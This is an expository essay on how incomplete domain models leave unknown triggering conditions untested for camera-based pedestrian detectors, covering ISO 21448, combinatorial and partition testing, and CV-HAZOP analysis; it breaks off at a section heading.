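# Unknown triggering events from incomplete domain models, and how validating the model addresses them

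## Domain models, triggering events and the ways a model can be incomplete

A domain model is a structured description of the operating conditions that engineers consider relevant to a classifier, such as lighting, weather or the kind of person in view. They use it to plan the safety analysis, decide which data to collect and choose tests. It matters most for learned classifiers that interpret camera images, because nobody can specify pixel by pixel what a pedestrian looks like.

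A domain model has to leave things out. A street has more properties than anyone can list, and even a short list yields more combinations than a team can test. Most omissions do no harm, but occasionally an unlisted condition makes the classifier fail, and the team has not tested for it because it was not in the model. In safety engineering, a triggering event is a condition that activates a weakness of the system and can lead to a hazard. An unknown triggering event is one missing from both the domain model and the safety analysis.

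### A pedestrian detector and its ten dimensions

In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues modelled a car with a camera-based detector approaching an intersection with traffic lights while a child jaywalks. They did this work at the car-parts supplier Bosch, starting from the vulnerable-road-user tests of the crash-rating programme Euro NCAP. Their expert analysis produced ten dimensions, seven for the visual surroundings and three for the person.

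| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Time of day | morning, day, evening, night |
| Haze or fog | no, yes |
| Street condition | five, including dry, wet, icy and snow |
| Sky | three, including cloudy and clear |
| Rain | no, yes |
| Reflection on road | no, yes |
| Shadow on road | no, yes |
| Type of person | adult, child |
| Pose | pedestrian, jogger, cyclist |
| Contrast to background | low, high |

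A dimension is one aspect of the domain, and a value is one of the options listed for that dimension. A cell is a combination of one value from each dimension. The model has 4 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 11,520 cells, far more than the few dozen tests a project might plan for one scene.

One of those cells combines daytime, no haze, a dry street, a cloudy sky, no rain, no reflection, a shadow on the road, a walking child and high contrast. Gladisch and colleagues call this an abstract test, which somebody still has to turn into a concrete image. Many different images would fit it, since the child could wear a red or grey coat and stand eight or forty metres away, and the image could be well exposed or washed out.

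The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which the designers intend the system to function. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) defines a hierarchical taxonomy for writing one, with static and dynamic attributes. A domain model describes the ODD in more detail, but it can still omit part of what the ODD includes. For example, an ODD for the detector might read "urban streets, day and night, any weather". This includes people in wheelchairs, since nothing in the wording excludes them, but the table above has no value for them.

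### From a condition on the road to a hazard

The causal vocabulary comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The current edition dates from 2022, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since marked it for revision. The standard covers hazards that arise even though the vehicle works as built, for example because it cannot perceive its surroundings correctly. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers hardware failures and software faults.

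In the chain of events that ISO (2022) describes, a condition in the driving scenario activates a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap or error in the specification or a limit of technical performance, such as the range of a sensor. If the insufficiency lies in one component, that component produces a deficient output. This output, alone or together with deficient outputs from other components, then contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. The behaviour causes harm only if it occurs in a situation where it can hurt somebody and is not brought under control in time.

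Suppose a man in a wheelchair crosses the road at dusk. The network's functional insufficiency is that it recognises seated figures poorly, because its training images contained hardly any. The detector reports no pedestrian, and the car does not brake. If a radar independently reports an obstacle, the car may still brake. ISO would then call the detector's weakness a multiple-point insufficiency, because it leads to hazardous behaviour only when combined with a weakness elsewhere.

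Whether something is a triggering event therefore depends on the system. The same man at the same crossing is not a triggering event for a detector that recognises wheelchairs, so a team that replaces its network cannot simply reuse the old list.

"Triggering event" and "triggering condition" refer to the same thing. The forerunner of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), used "triggering event" for the specific conditions of a driving scenario that initiate a system reaction possibly leading to a hazardous event. In 2022 ISO replaced it with "triggering condition". The new term fits better because ISO defines an event as an occurrence at a point in time, which does not describe fog well. ISO also added a note that several conditions may build up gradually. Usage still varies, and FAME's *Triggering condition* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy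 for automated mobility, uses the new name with the 2019 definition.

ISO also sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know them and whether they are hazardous. Area 1 holds known scenarios that are not hazardous, Area 2 known hazardous scenarios, Area 3 unknown hazardous scenarios, and Area 4 unknown scenarios that are not hazardous. ISO's draft of the same title (2021) has a chapter on Area 2 and another on Area 3. In the 2019 text, ISO assigned verification mainly to Area 2 and validation mainly to Area 3. When a test driver discovers the wheelchair problem, that scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2, and a successful redesign moves it to Area 1.

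A scenario can also move in the other direction. Suppose the first version of the detector happened to recognise wheelchair users, although nobody had tested for it, so the scenario was in Area 4. If a later round of training removes that ability, the scenario moves to Area 3, and every planned test still passes because none of them covers it.

### Five defects of a domain model

A model can fail to represent its domain in five ways, and each leaves a different trace in the tests.

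The first defect is a *missing dimension*. Gladisch and colleagues mention blur, occlusion and poor exposure as known hazards for computer vision, but their example has no dimension for any of them. A child half hidden behind a parked van therefore belongs to the same cell as a child in full view. The team met a real case in a related model of roads and lanes. They later added road friction as its sixteenth dimension, and all their earlier tests had implicitly fixed friction at "normal".

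Test data can cover a factor that nobody listed if the factor happens to vary enough by chance. When Gladisch and colleagues instead gave the 420 existing road tests random friction values, nine of ten trials already contained every pair of values, and the tenth lacked only one pair. But nobody can tell whether chance variation has covered a factor unless its values were recorded.

A *missing value* is a narrower defect, in which the dimension exists but its list of options is too short. The pose dimension lists pedestrian, jogger and cyclist, but not wheelchair users, people on electric scooters or somebody who has fallen onto the road. A missing value is easier to find than a missing dimension because a reviewer can read the list and ask what else belongs on it.

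Sometimes the model includes the option, but the option is *too coarse*. "Haze or fog: yes" covers both thin morning haze and fog that limits a driver's view to thirty metres. One image of thin haze is enough for the planning tool to report the option as covered, so the detector may be released without ever having been exposed to dense fog. A single option for rain has the same problem because it covers both drizzle and cloudbursts.

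The fourth defect is a *wrong constraint*. Modellers use constraints to remove combinations that cannot occur. Gladisch and colleagues give the rule, purely as an illustration, that a wet or icy street always shows a reflection. It removes 2,304 of the 11,520 cells, a fifth of the model. Yet ice under frost can look dull, and so can damp, rough asphalt under an overcast sky. If the rule is false, cells that can occur go untested, and the coverage figure does not drop, because the tool counts only permitted combinations. Modellers also use constraints to exclude conditions outside the ODD, so the model should show whether a cell is absent because it is impossible or because the designers decided not to support it.

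The last problem is *wrong assumed frequencies*. The ten-dimension table contains no frequencies because Gladisch and colleagues are concerned with individual tests, not averages. Anyone who wants to infer an error rate in operation has to add them, and if they are wrong, the inferred rate can be wrong even when no cell is missing and every test is sound. Suppose the detector misses 5 per cent of pedestrians at night with low contrast and 0.1 per cent otherwise. If the team assumes that the difficult condition makes up 2 per cent of encounters, the expected miss rate is about 0.2 per cent. If the true share is 20 per cent, for example because the cars operate through a northern winter, the rate is about 1.1 per cent, more than five times as high.

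### Three questions about a test result

Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian in every test image, and the images together contain every permitted pair of values from the table. These results show that the detector works on the tests and that the tests cover the model. They don't show whether the model covers the domain, which is the subject of domain model validation.

An experiment by Gladisch and colleagues shows how different the last two questions can be. They measured the coverage of Cityscapes, a public collection of street images. Because they lacked detailed metadata, they built the model from the labels in the images. Each of 34 classes, such as car, person or tunnel, became a dimension with the values present and absent. The training images contained 89.8 per cent of the 2,244 possible pairs of values, and the validation images 82.9 per cent. The analysis was useful in revealing,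 for instance, that no validation image had a tunnel label. But none of the 34 classes describes rain, fog or darkness, so a collection photographed entirely in dry daylight could have reached the same percentages.

Gladisch and colleagues limit their guarantee to *known*, relevant effects, all of which must be present in a test set. Their method suits that purpose, and a tool can compute whether a test set meets the requirement. However, a reader would be wrong to take a high coverage figure as an answer to the third question.

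Developers usually derive their tests from the same simplified model of reality that they used to design the system. If the model is wrong, the tests have the same error and still pass. In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, Poddey, Brade and colleagues call the result a misleading argument and consider it worse than missing evidence. That seems right, because a team that knows it has no tests for seated figures will be cautious, while full test coverage of a model that omits them appears to justify release.

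They also distinguish verification from validation. Verification compares two representations that people can, at least in principle, write down completely, such as a test set and a model, while validation compares a representation with the world.

### Rare conditions and conditions outside the ODD

A child on a snow-covered street at night is rare in most cities, but the table includes this case. The team knows about it and can stage it, simulate it or send a car north in January to record it, though cost is an obstacle. The wheelchair user may well be more common on a given street and still be missing from the model. Engineers tend to call both "edge cases", which hides that they need different remedies. Collecting more images for cells with few examples helps with the first, but it helps with the second only if a wheelchair happens to appear in an image and somebody notices.

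If the designers exclude snow from the ODD, nobody expects the detector to work in it, but the driver or the system has to recognise that it is snowing and respond. ISO classes a driver's activation of the system outside its ODD as direct misuse, even if the car has no function to prevent it, and treats foreseeable direct misuse as a potential triggering condition. A narrower ODD therefore reduces what the domain model has to cover but adds a boundary that the driver or the system must monitor. Designers also cannot exclude factors they have never thought of.

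### Why nobody can prove a model complete

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, by Gansch and Adee, distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty with a thought experiment about a universe of two planets. An observer who knows only the probability of finding a planet in some region faces aleatory uncertainty, the randomness within a probabilistic model. Epistemic uncertainty arises if the planets are lumpy but the observer's equations treat them as points. Newton's laws still hold, but the predictions are slightly off. The observer is aware of this uncertainty, and a better description of the planets would improve the predictions. Ontological uncertainty is complete ignorance, within the model, of a relevant aspect of the system. In the example, the planets move in a way that neither the probabilistic model nor the equations allow, because there is a third planet and the observer had no idea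 that anything was missing.

For the detector, aleatory uncertainty is about whether it will miss the next pedestrian in fog, given a known miss rate. Epistemic uncertainty is about the miss rate itself, which is estimated from perhaps two hundred foggy images, and it shrinks as more images are collected. If nobody has thought of occlusion, the half-hidden child is missing from the model, like the third planet. Another ten thousand images of children in full view would make the team more confident without helping them discover this gap.

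Gansch and Adee admit that the border between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. Their rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty its correctness. They add a subjective sign, the degree of surprise at newly observed behaviour. They would express this as conditional entropy, which is roughly the information about the real system that the model leaves undetermined. The definition is neat, but conditional entropy is difficult to measure before release, because calculating it would require knowing how the real system behaves, including the part that the model lacks.

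A proof of completeness faces the same obstacle, because it would need a full list of relevant conditions to check the model against, and any such list is another model. Poddey and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call an open context, an environment with infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, which nobody can express in a formally complete way. They imagine an omniscient observer who could sort every possible combination of purpose, environment and system into valid and invalid. Validation would reduce to verification if that observer's list were available, but no such list exists.

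Two features of an open context make a domain model even harder to complete. First, the context changes, so a model that is adequate at release can become inadequate when a new kind of vehicle appears on the pavement. Second, what counts as relevant depends on the system. In an example from Poddey and colleagues, metal structures matter to a radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant until somebody fits a thermal sensor. Experts therefore cannot decide what a domain model should contain by studying streets alone. They would also have to know which properties of an image affect the network's output, and with a learned classifier they know this only in part.

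Poddey and colleagues describe development as a series of simplifications, each built on the one before. If one step drops a relevant condition, adding detail in later steps cannot restore it, and the developers have to return to the step where they dropped it. For example, if the ten dimensions do not include occlusion, splitting fog into five densities will not add it.

Poddey and colleagues ask developers to state the assumptions behind every simplification, support each with sufficient evidence and keep checking them after release. For the detector, one assumption would be that every person on the road fits one of three poses. A monitor could check this by recording each object that a radar tracks at walking pace where the camera detects nobody. This check does not depend on the list of poses. Poddey and colleagues want monitors to lie outside the model so that they do not share its limitations.

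It is harder to decide how much evidence is sufficient. ISO ties validation to acceptance criteria for risk, and developers must show with enough confidence that they meet these criteria. In a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, Wan (2025) found no mature method even for identifying triggering conditions systematically. Poddey and colleagues concede that setting quality criteria for the overall argument is itself complex, because the criteria depend on how much risk society tolerates, which changes.

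## Why abstraction leaves conditions untested

Engineers keep a domain model small because every dimension they add multiplies the number of cells. The ten-dimension pedestrian model of Gladisch and colleagues has 11,520 cells. An eleventh dimension for occlusion, with the values none, partial and heavy, would raise that to 34,560. The same team's model of roads and lanes has fifteen dimensions and about 1.8 × 10¹² cells. A simulator running one test per second would need about 57,000 years to test each cell once.

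A team can abstract the model by leaving out dimensions or merging values, or it can test only some of the model's cells. In practice it will do both, and either step can leave a condition untested.

### How 21 tests cover 321 pairs

Combinatorial testing is a software engineering method for choosing which cells to test. The team chooses tests so that every combination of values from any *t* dimensions appears in at least one test, rather than testing every complete combination. Testers call this t-wise coverage, or pairwise coverage when *t* is 2.

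Testing pairs saves so much work because one test contains many pairs. The model's ten dimensions form 45 pairs, so a test that sets all ten contains 45 pairs of values. The test with the walking child in daylight, for example, contains daytime with a dry street, daytime with a child, and a dry street with high contrast. The whole model has only 323 pairs of values, or 321 under the rule that a wet or icy street always shows a reflection. PICT, the open-source tool that Gladisch and colleagues used, found a set of 21 tests that covers all 321. Together those tests contain 945 pairs, counting repeats. Any set that covers every pair needs at least 20 tests, because the five street conditions and four times of day make 20 pairs, and each test can contain only one of them.

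With the same rule in place, 9,216 cells remain. The tool produced these test sets for them:

| Coverage | Combinations to cover | Tests generated |
|---|---|---|
| two-way (pairwise) | 321 | 21 |
| three-way | 2,217 | 73 |
| four-way | 9,866 | 210 |
| five-way | 29,600 | 544 |
| six-way | 60,704 | 1,224 |
| eight-way | 75,424 | 4,393 |

Eight-way coverage takes almost half as many tests as there are cells, so the method greatly reduces testing only when *t* is small. For small *t*, the reduction is larger for larger models, because the number of pairwise tests grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of dimensions, while the number of cells grows exponentially. The road-and-lane model has over a hundred million times as many cells as the pedestrian model, yet 420 tests cover all its pairs.

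Gladisch and colleagues also drew tests at random to approximate driving without a plan. Over 100 trials, sets of 21 random tests typically missed 28 or 29 pairs, sets of 50 missed about three, and sets of 100 usually missed none. The team concludes that planned selection needs far less data. This matters most on a test track, where somebody has to set up a dummy child for each run, and less for recorded images, which can be collected by the thousand. Real driving would probably miss more pairs than the random draws did, since snow is much rarer on most roads than in a list of five street conditions.

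### What full coverage guarantees

Pairwise coverage guarantees that the team tries every permitted pair of listed values at least once, but not every triple. Time of day, street condition and contrast form 40 triples, and 21 tests can contain at most 21 of them, so at least 19 go untested. One of these may be a low-contrast pedestrian on a wet street at night, even though the tests include each pair of those conditions in a different image. The team can still list the triples it has skipped, and it can raise *t* to three if it is concerned about them.

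The tool cannot list what the model lacks, and a wrong constraint may barely change the number of pairs. For example, the rule about reflections removes a fifth of the cells but only two of the 323 pairs: a wet street without a reflection and an icy street without one. Comparing the tool's output with and without the rule would therefore show almost no difference.

The effect on the tests is much larger. Without the rule, pairwise coverage would require at least one image of a wet street and one of an icy street, both without a reflection. Even 21 cells picked at random would have about a 99 per cent chance of including such a case. The rule reduces that chance to zero, and raising *t* does not change this.

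### The road-friction experiment

Gladisch and colleagues built their road-and-lane model to generate road networks for a simulator. One part describes the road, including its type, shape and elevation, and the other describes the lanes, including their width and the colour of their markings. The team later added road friction, which has four values: very low, low, normal and high.

| Model | Dimensions | Cells | Pairs | Tests |
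|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 7 | 272,160 | 1,185 | 185 |
| Lanes | 8 | 6.8 × 10⁶ | 1,789 | 210 |
| Roads and lanes | 15 | 1.8 × 10¹² | 6,604 | 420 |
| Roads, lanes and friction | 16 | 7.4 × 10¹² | 7,088 | 420 |

Adding friction quadruples the number of cells and adds 484 pairs. A team that plans its tests from scratch still needs only 420 tests, because some of the other dimensions have so many values that the tests they require can also include all four levels of friction.

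A team in the middle of a project would rather keep its existing tests and their results. Friction was normal in all 420 tests, so they covered the 121 new pairs that include normal friction and missed the other 363. PICT generated 63 more tests to cover those. The original 420 tests had full coverage of the old model and still cover about 95 per cent of the new one, although none of them contains a slippery road.

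Gladisch and colleagues call 63 an upper bound because a property that never varies is the worst case. In their ten trials with random friction values, the same 420 tests needed at most one more test.

Testers should vary the conditions that the model leaves out and record those variations. For the pedestrian detector, this means photographing different children in different coats, in front of different buildings, with more than one camera. Simulators need particular care, because a parameter that nobody sets keeps its default value in every run.

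Chance variation worked so well here partly because the test set was large. Suppose all four friction values are equally likely. In the pedestrian suite of 21 tests, each street condition appears about four times, so the probability that a given friction value is missing from all four is about 32 per cent. For a road feature that appears in twenty tests, the probability is 0.3 per cent. Very low friction is also much rarer on real roads than one case in four, so a team that relies on chance needs more recordings than the experiment suggests.

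The experiment counted pairs and did not involve a classifier, so it does not show whether the 63 extra tests would have exposed any errors. It also does not show whether friction matters to a camera-based detector at all, since a camera records the shine of a wet road but not its grip.

### The uniformity hypothesis

One image can stand for a whole cell only if the other images in the cell would give the same result. Testers call this assumption the uniformity hypothesis. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) illustrates it with a car's braking system, where the tester has divided speed into ranges. If the hypothesis holds for the range from 30 to 80 km/h, tests at 35 km/h and 72 km/h give the same result.

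This hypothesis is too strong for a learned classifier. Two photographs of a walking child on a dry street differ in many details, and a network may recognise the child in one and miss it in the other. Wiesbrock and Großmann therefore adapt the hypothesis so that all tests in a cell have the same *probability* of failing. They also use it to decide how fine a model should be, for instance whether to divide people's heights into four ranges or ten. The modeller should keep splitting cells until they expect the probability of failure to be constant within each.

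That rule is sensible, but it relies on what the modeller expects. A modeller who has never thought of occlusion will believe that the cell with the walking child is uniform and stop splitting it. Researchers can check this belief against a classifier's errors only if they have many images from that cell. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that a team needs at least 9,326 tests in one cell to test a claimed failure rate of 5 per cent to within half a percentage point, even if it accepts a 20 per cent risk of error in either direction. A pairwise suite supplies only one image for each of the few cells it covers.

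### A hidden factor in 2 per cent of the images

A small calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose the detector misses 1 per cent of the children in a cell when it has a clear view of them, and 40 per cent when a parked van hides half the child. The model has no dimension for occlusion, so this is a hidden factor. In operation it affects 2 per cent of the images that belong to the cell. The true error rate is then

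0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 40% = 1.78%.

Occlusion accounts for 0.8 of those 1.78 percentage points, so the 2 per cent of images with occlusion produce 45 per cent of the errors.

If the team tests with a simulator that never puts anything between the car and the child, the team will measure about 1 per cent, and after 100,000 simulated images it will have a narrow margin of error around the wrong number.

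Photographs of real streets give the team at least some chance of testing the condition. If it picks 21 of them at random, the probability that none shows a half-hidden child is 0.98²¹, or about 65 per cent. This is true whether all 21 images come from one cell or one comes from each of 21 cells, provided that half-hidden children are equally common in all of them. Even when such a child appears, the detector will find it more often than not, so the probability that the 21 tests include at least one failure with a half-hidden child is only about 16 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, the team would need 373 images, and somebody would still have to look at the failures and notice the van.

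Images that are redundant for pairwise coverage still give an unlisted condition more chances to appear. A hundred random images have an 87 per cent probability of including at least one half-hidden child, compared with 35 per cent for 21 images. Gladisch and colleagues reasonably count 79 of the hundred as a waste, because 21 planned images cover the pairs about as well. A team can cover the pairs systematically and also give unlisted conditions more chances to appear by collecting several different photographs for each planned combination.

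The hidden factor also makes a cell's error rate unstable. If the cars move to a district with more parked vans and the share of occluded children rises from 2 to 10 per cent, the error rate climbs from 1.78 to 4.9 per cent. Nothing in the model accounts for the increase, because neither the network nor any listed condition has changed.

Splitting the cell by occlusion would solve the problem by separating cases with a 1 per cent error rate from those with a 40 per cent error rate. If the colour of the child's coat is unrelated to occlusion, splitting by colour would leave the same mix of clear and obstructed views in both halves, each with an error rate of 1.78 per cent. Adding detail to a model therefore does not necessarily make its cells more uniform.

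### Do a few conditions cause most failures?

Pairwise and three-way testing also assume that most faults need only a few conditions to come together. This assumption is well supported for conventional software. Gladisch and colleagues cite case studies, some of them on spacecraft and medical software, in which a single parameter or two interacting parameters caused many of the errors. Other studies found that testing all combinations of four to six parameters was enough to reveal every fault in servers and databases. Few conditions are needed because programmers write branches that depend on two or three variables, and any test that sets those variables the right way will trigger a mistake in the branch.

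A neural network does not have a separate branch for each condition. In *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, Lanus and Freeman point out that developers use machine learning when combinations of features determine the answer, since a function with one decisive feature generally doesn't need it. This is some reason to expect more complicated interactions, but it doesn't prove that they are common.

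Learned classifiers also fail less consistently than conventional programs. One test is enough to expose a combination of three conditions that always crashes a program, but a detector may fail on only some images of the same combination. If it misses 40 per cent of pedestrians under that combination, a single test passes with a probability of 60 per cent, and the tool will report the combination as covered. It takes six independent images to see at least one miss with a probability of 95 per cent. Even if the premise held for learned classifiers, a suite with one image per test could therefore cover every combination and still overlook the fault.

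In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) tried the method on two prototypes of an automatic emergency brake. They derived a model of vehicles, pedestrians, speeds and positions from the Euro NCAP test protocols, ran the tests in a simulator, and distinguished five types of crash. Pairwise coverage required 978 tests and three-way coverage required 21,418. With the first prototype, the pairwise tests produced 36 crashes, but none into the vehicle in front. The three-way tests produced 1,851 crashes covering all five types, including two into the vehicle in front.

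The size of the three-way suite alone could explain why it found the missing crash type, which may not require an interaction of three parameters. The suite produced two such crashes in 21,418 tests, or about one in 10,700. Klück and colleagues also ran ten sets of 978 random tests on the same prototype, which produced one crash into the vehicle in front, or one in 9,780. The three-way suite therefore found such crashes no more often per test than random selection did.

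The results from the second prototype support planned selection more strongly. The 9,780 random tests never produced a frontal collision with the second pedestrian, while the pairwise suite produced one and the three-way suite produced 286. The pairwise suite found all five types of crash this time, including 57 crashes into the vehicle in front. The two prototypes had the same task and the same domain model, so the value of *t* that a team needs depends on the system as well as the model.

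Klück and colleagues write that the upper limit of *t* for driving systems still has to be found. Their pairwise suite contained only 42 per cent of the three-way combinations and 13 per cent of the four-way ones, so it could have missed failures that depend on the others. They also name the completeness of the model as a significant concern for their results. They tested whole braking functions, including the control of the brakes, so the crashes in their tests are little evidence about the errors of a perception network by itself.

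Newer evidence, limited to classifiers, comes from *TestifAI*, in which Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's results under one or two disturbances can predict how it performs under three or four. They used five trained models, one each for handwritten digits, small photographs, objects in driving scenes, German traffic signs and pairs of questions in English. Each disturbance altered the input in a controlled way, for instance by blurring, darkening or enlarging an image, and had five levels of severity plus zero for no change. Three disturbances give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 configurations, of which 91 involve at most two disturbances and 125 involve all three.

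If disturbances acted independently, one could predict a model's accuracy under several at once by multiplying its accuracies under each. In an example from Arif and colleagues, a model classifies 90 per cent of inputs correctly under one disturbance, 80 per cent under another and 70 per cent under a third. Its expected accuracy under all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent. Since disturbances often interact, Arif and colleagues instead trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the results of the 91 simpler configurations. They report an aggregate error of less than 7 per cent for combinations of three and four disturbances, using 60 to 80 per cent less computation.

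This is encouraging for testing with small *t*, because much of a classifier's behaviour under several disturbances seems to follow from its behaviour under pairs. Individual predictions vary more in accuracy. Over 90 per cent were within ten percentage points of the true value, but that count includes the forest's 91 training configurations. In the region where all three disturbances were at least moderately severe, which had no training results, the largest error was about 11 points. Digits and traffic signs were harder to predict than the other three tasks.

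Arif and colleagues predict average accuracy over a set of images, which is different from finding the particular combination of disturbances that makes a detector fail. They acknowledge that their predictions can be wrong when three or more disturbances interact in ways that pairs do not reveal, and they found that a modest number of tests with three disturbances improved the predictions. A team that relies on pairwise coverage could similarly test a few dozen triples to check whether the results are surprising. However, the user has to choose the disturbances in advance, and Arif and colleagues recommend their tool for exploring a given family of disturbances, not for discovering new ones.

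In May 2025, Lanus and Freeman described an experiment to find which combinations matter. Researchers build one test set that contains all the interactions under study. For each interaction, they train a new model from scratch on data that lack it, then compare the model's results on test images with and without that interaction. Applied to aircraft in satellite images, the method showed that image resolution, hour of day and landscape type affected both how many aircraft the model found and how many of its detections were right. The season affected only the number found, and the maximum viewing angle affected neither.

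Unlike most other methods, an experiment of this kind can justify removing a dimension. However, it needs a separate training run for every interaction and works only for properties that somebody has recorded for each image. Lanus and Freeman warn that coverage figures can mislead if a model leaves out important features, and that developers may not know the relevant conditions in advance. They also knew of no work that had used combinatorial testing to locate faults in AI systems. Without such work, nobody can count how many conditions a typical failure of a perception network involves, and the premise remains a plausible assumption carried over from conventional software.

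### The dispute over partition testing

In partition testing, a tester divides a program's inputs into classes, or cells, and tries one or a few inputs from each. A domain model divides images in the same way. Software engineers argued about cells that mix success and failure long before they applied the idea to neural networks. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, argued that passing such tests is weak evidence of a program's reliability.

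Their reasoning starts from an ideal case in which every class of inputs is homogeneous, meaning that the program either succeeds on all its members or fails on all of them. One way to obtain such classes is to group inputs by both the output the specification requires and the output the program gives. If a tester tried one input from every class and all the tests passed, the program would be correct. But the program fails on the classes where the two outputs differ, so a tester who could list all the classes would already know whether it is correct.

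Hamlet and Taylor use the example of a program that sorts triangles into types. The tester enters an equilateral triangle, and the program outputs "equilateral". The program may also label some isosceles triangles equilateral, but the tester will never find them by entering only equilateral ones. For the pedestrian detector, the corresponding class would be "pedestrian present, none reported", and nobody can list its members before testing.

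Real classes therefore contain both failing and passing inputs. After a failure in the field, one can always blame the partition, because some finer division would have separated the failing inputs from the rest. Hamlet and Taylor compare this to shooting an arrow and then painting the target around it. The same is true of the half-hidden child. The missing dimension looks obvious after an accident, but a more diligent team would not necessarily have found it by refining the ten dimensions it had.

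Testing can aim to find failures, which calls for strange inputs, or to gain confidence in how well a program will do in daily use, which calls for inputs that resemble daily use. A pairwise suite is made for finding failures, so its pass rate is not an estimate of reliability. Wiesbrock and Großmann saw this when they selected images for an object detector by two-, three- and four-way coverage. The results did not reproduce the developers' quality figures, and the selected images resembled the training data less and less as coverage rose from two-way to four-way.

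Partitions also turned out to help surprisingly little with finding failures. In simulations published in 1984, Duran and Ntafos found that partition testing had only a slight advantage over testing the same number of inputs drawn at random. Hamlet and Taylor varied the assumptions and obtained similar results. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reviews the replies to this work, beginning with a mathematical analysis that Weyuker and Jeng published in 1991. Their analysis showed that partition testing can be better or much worse than random testing, depending on whether the partition groups the failing inputs together and whether the tester samples the class that contains them.

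Suppose a program's inputs fall into two classes of equal size, and the program fails on 20 per cent of the inputs in class A and on none in class B, which is 10 per cent overall. Ten random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Five tests in each class do so with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, a very small gain for the work of defining the classes. If the tester puts one test in A and nine in B, perhaps because B looks more complicated, the probability drops to 20 per cent.

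Chen and Yu drew a practical rule from this, proportional sampling, which makes the number of tests in each class proportional to the size of the class. They proved that, under certain conditions, this is the only way to divide up the tests that is at least as good as random testing wherever the failures lie, though the improvement may be small. A pairwise suite does not follow this rule, because the tool places tests wherever they cover the most new pairs.

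Weyuker and Jeng also show that partition testing and random testing are equally good if all classes have the same size, receive the same number of tests and contain the same number of failing inputs. A hidden factor unrelated to the listed dimensions produces this situation, because its failures fall evenly across the cells. Dividing the tests by weather and time of day then does not help find the half-hidden child. The division may help by accident if occlusion is more common in some cells than in others, for instance because more vans are parked in the street by day.

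Both sides in the dispute made simplifying assumptions. Chen and colleagues draw inputs within each class with equal probability, which they defend partly by arguing that nobody knows how customers will use a new product, though this is still disputed. They also ignore any knowledge of where failures are likely. Engineers usually have some such knowledge, and Hamlet and Taylor found partition testing more useful when testers build narrow classes around the failures they expect.

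They write that catastrophic failures may be so rare that random tests would not trigger one before the product is in use. They consider partition testing the only way to find such failures, and say a tester can construct the necessary cell of the partition from a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. For the pedestrian detector, a tester would create a cell for half-hidden children because the fault tree shows how occlusion could lead to a collision.

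## Expert analysis of what the model should contain

A fault tree can justify a cell for partly hidden children only if somebody has thought of occlusion. In expert analysis, people work through a fixed set of questions before they run any tests, so that identifying such conditions depends less on luck. The questions can come from a general model of how cameras capture a scene, a catalogue of road conditions, the system's design or the accident the system has to avoid.

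### A hazard and operability study

The chemical industry developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to find out how a plant could go wrong. *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (Mocellin, 2022) counts it among the most structured techniques for this purpose. The analysts choose a component, note what it is designed to do and pick one of its parameters, such as the flow through a pipe. They then combine the parameter with a guide word, such as "more", "less" or "other than", and ask, for example, what "less flow" could mean, what might cause it and what would follow. The University of Idaho's textbook chapter *HAZOP* describes the method as qualitative and intended to stimulate the participants' imagination.

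Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, of the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology, applied the method to computer vision and called the result CV-HAZOP. They preferred the method to fault trees because it works even when analysts know little about the system at the start and its guide words give them ideas.

The team first needed an equivalent of the pipes and valves, and chose the flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, meets one or more objects and enters the camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. Information can be lost at every stage. They divided this path into seven locations: the light sources, the medium, the single object, the relations between several objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm.

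The team described these locations with 52 parameters, including an object's texture, position and reflectance. It added ten guide words for vision to the seven standard ones, including some about space and time, such as "close" and "remote". That gives 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. At least three analysts covered each location and then compared their results. Some combinations were meaningless (for example, "close" does not apply to a camera's electronics), and others had several meanings. After a year, nine experts had produced a public checklist of 947 hazards.

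The same procedure can be tried on the ten-dimension pedestrian model:

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Possible meaning at the crossing | Defect in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium: transparency | less | Fog hides everything beyond thirty metres | "Haze or fog: yes" is too coarse |
| Several objects: position | close | A van parked close to the child hides half of her | No dimension for occlusion |
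| Camera electronics: exposure | more | Low sun washes out the image | No dimension for exposure |

The CV-HAZOP checklist includes occlusion and overexposure, so a team that had gone through it would have had to explain why its model contained neither.

The method needs a model of how the system gets its information and a lot of expert time, but no images or finished classifier. It is best at finding missing dimensions and overly coarse values, the latter because "more" and "less" prompt analysts to consider degree. It is weaker at finding missing values. A general model of vision has no parameter for the kind of person in view, so "other than" might lead an analyst to consider an unusual outline, but the analyst still has to think of a wheelchair. The study also varies one parameter at a time, so it gives analysts little reason to question a constraint that links two parameters, such as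 the rule that wet streets always show reflections. It does not estimate frequencies.

### Whether the listed hazards matter

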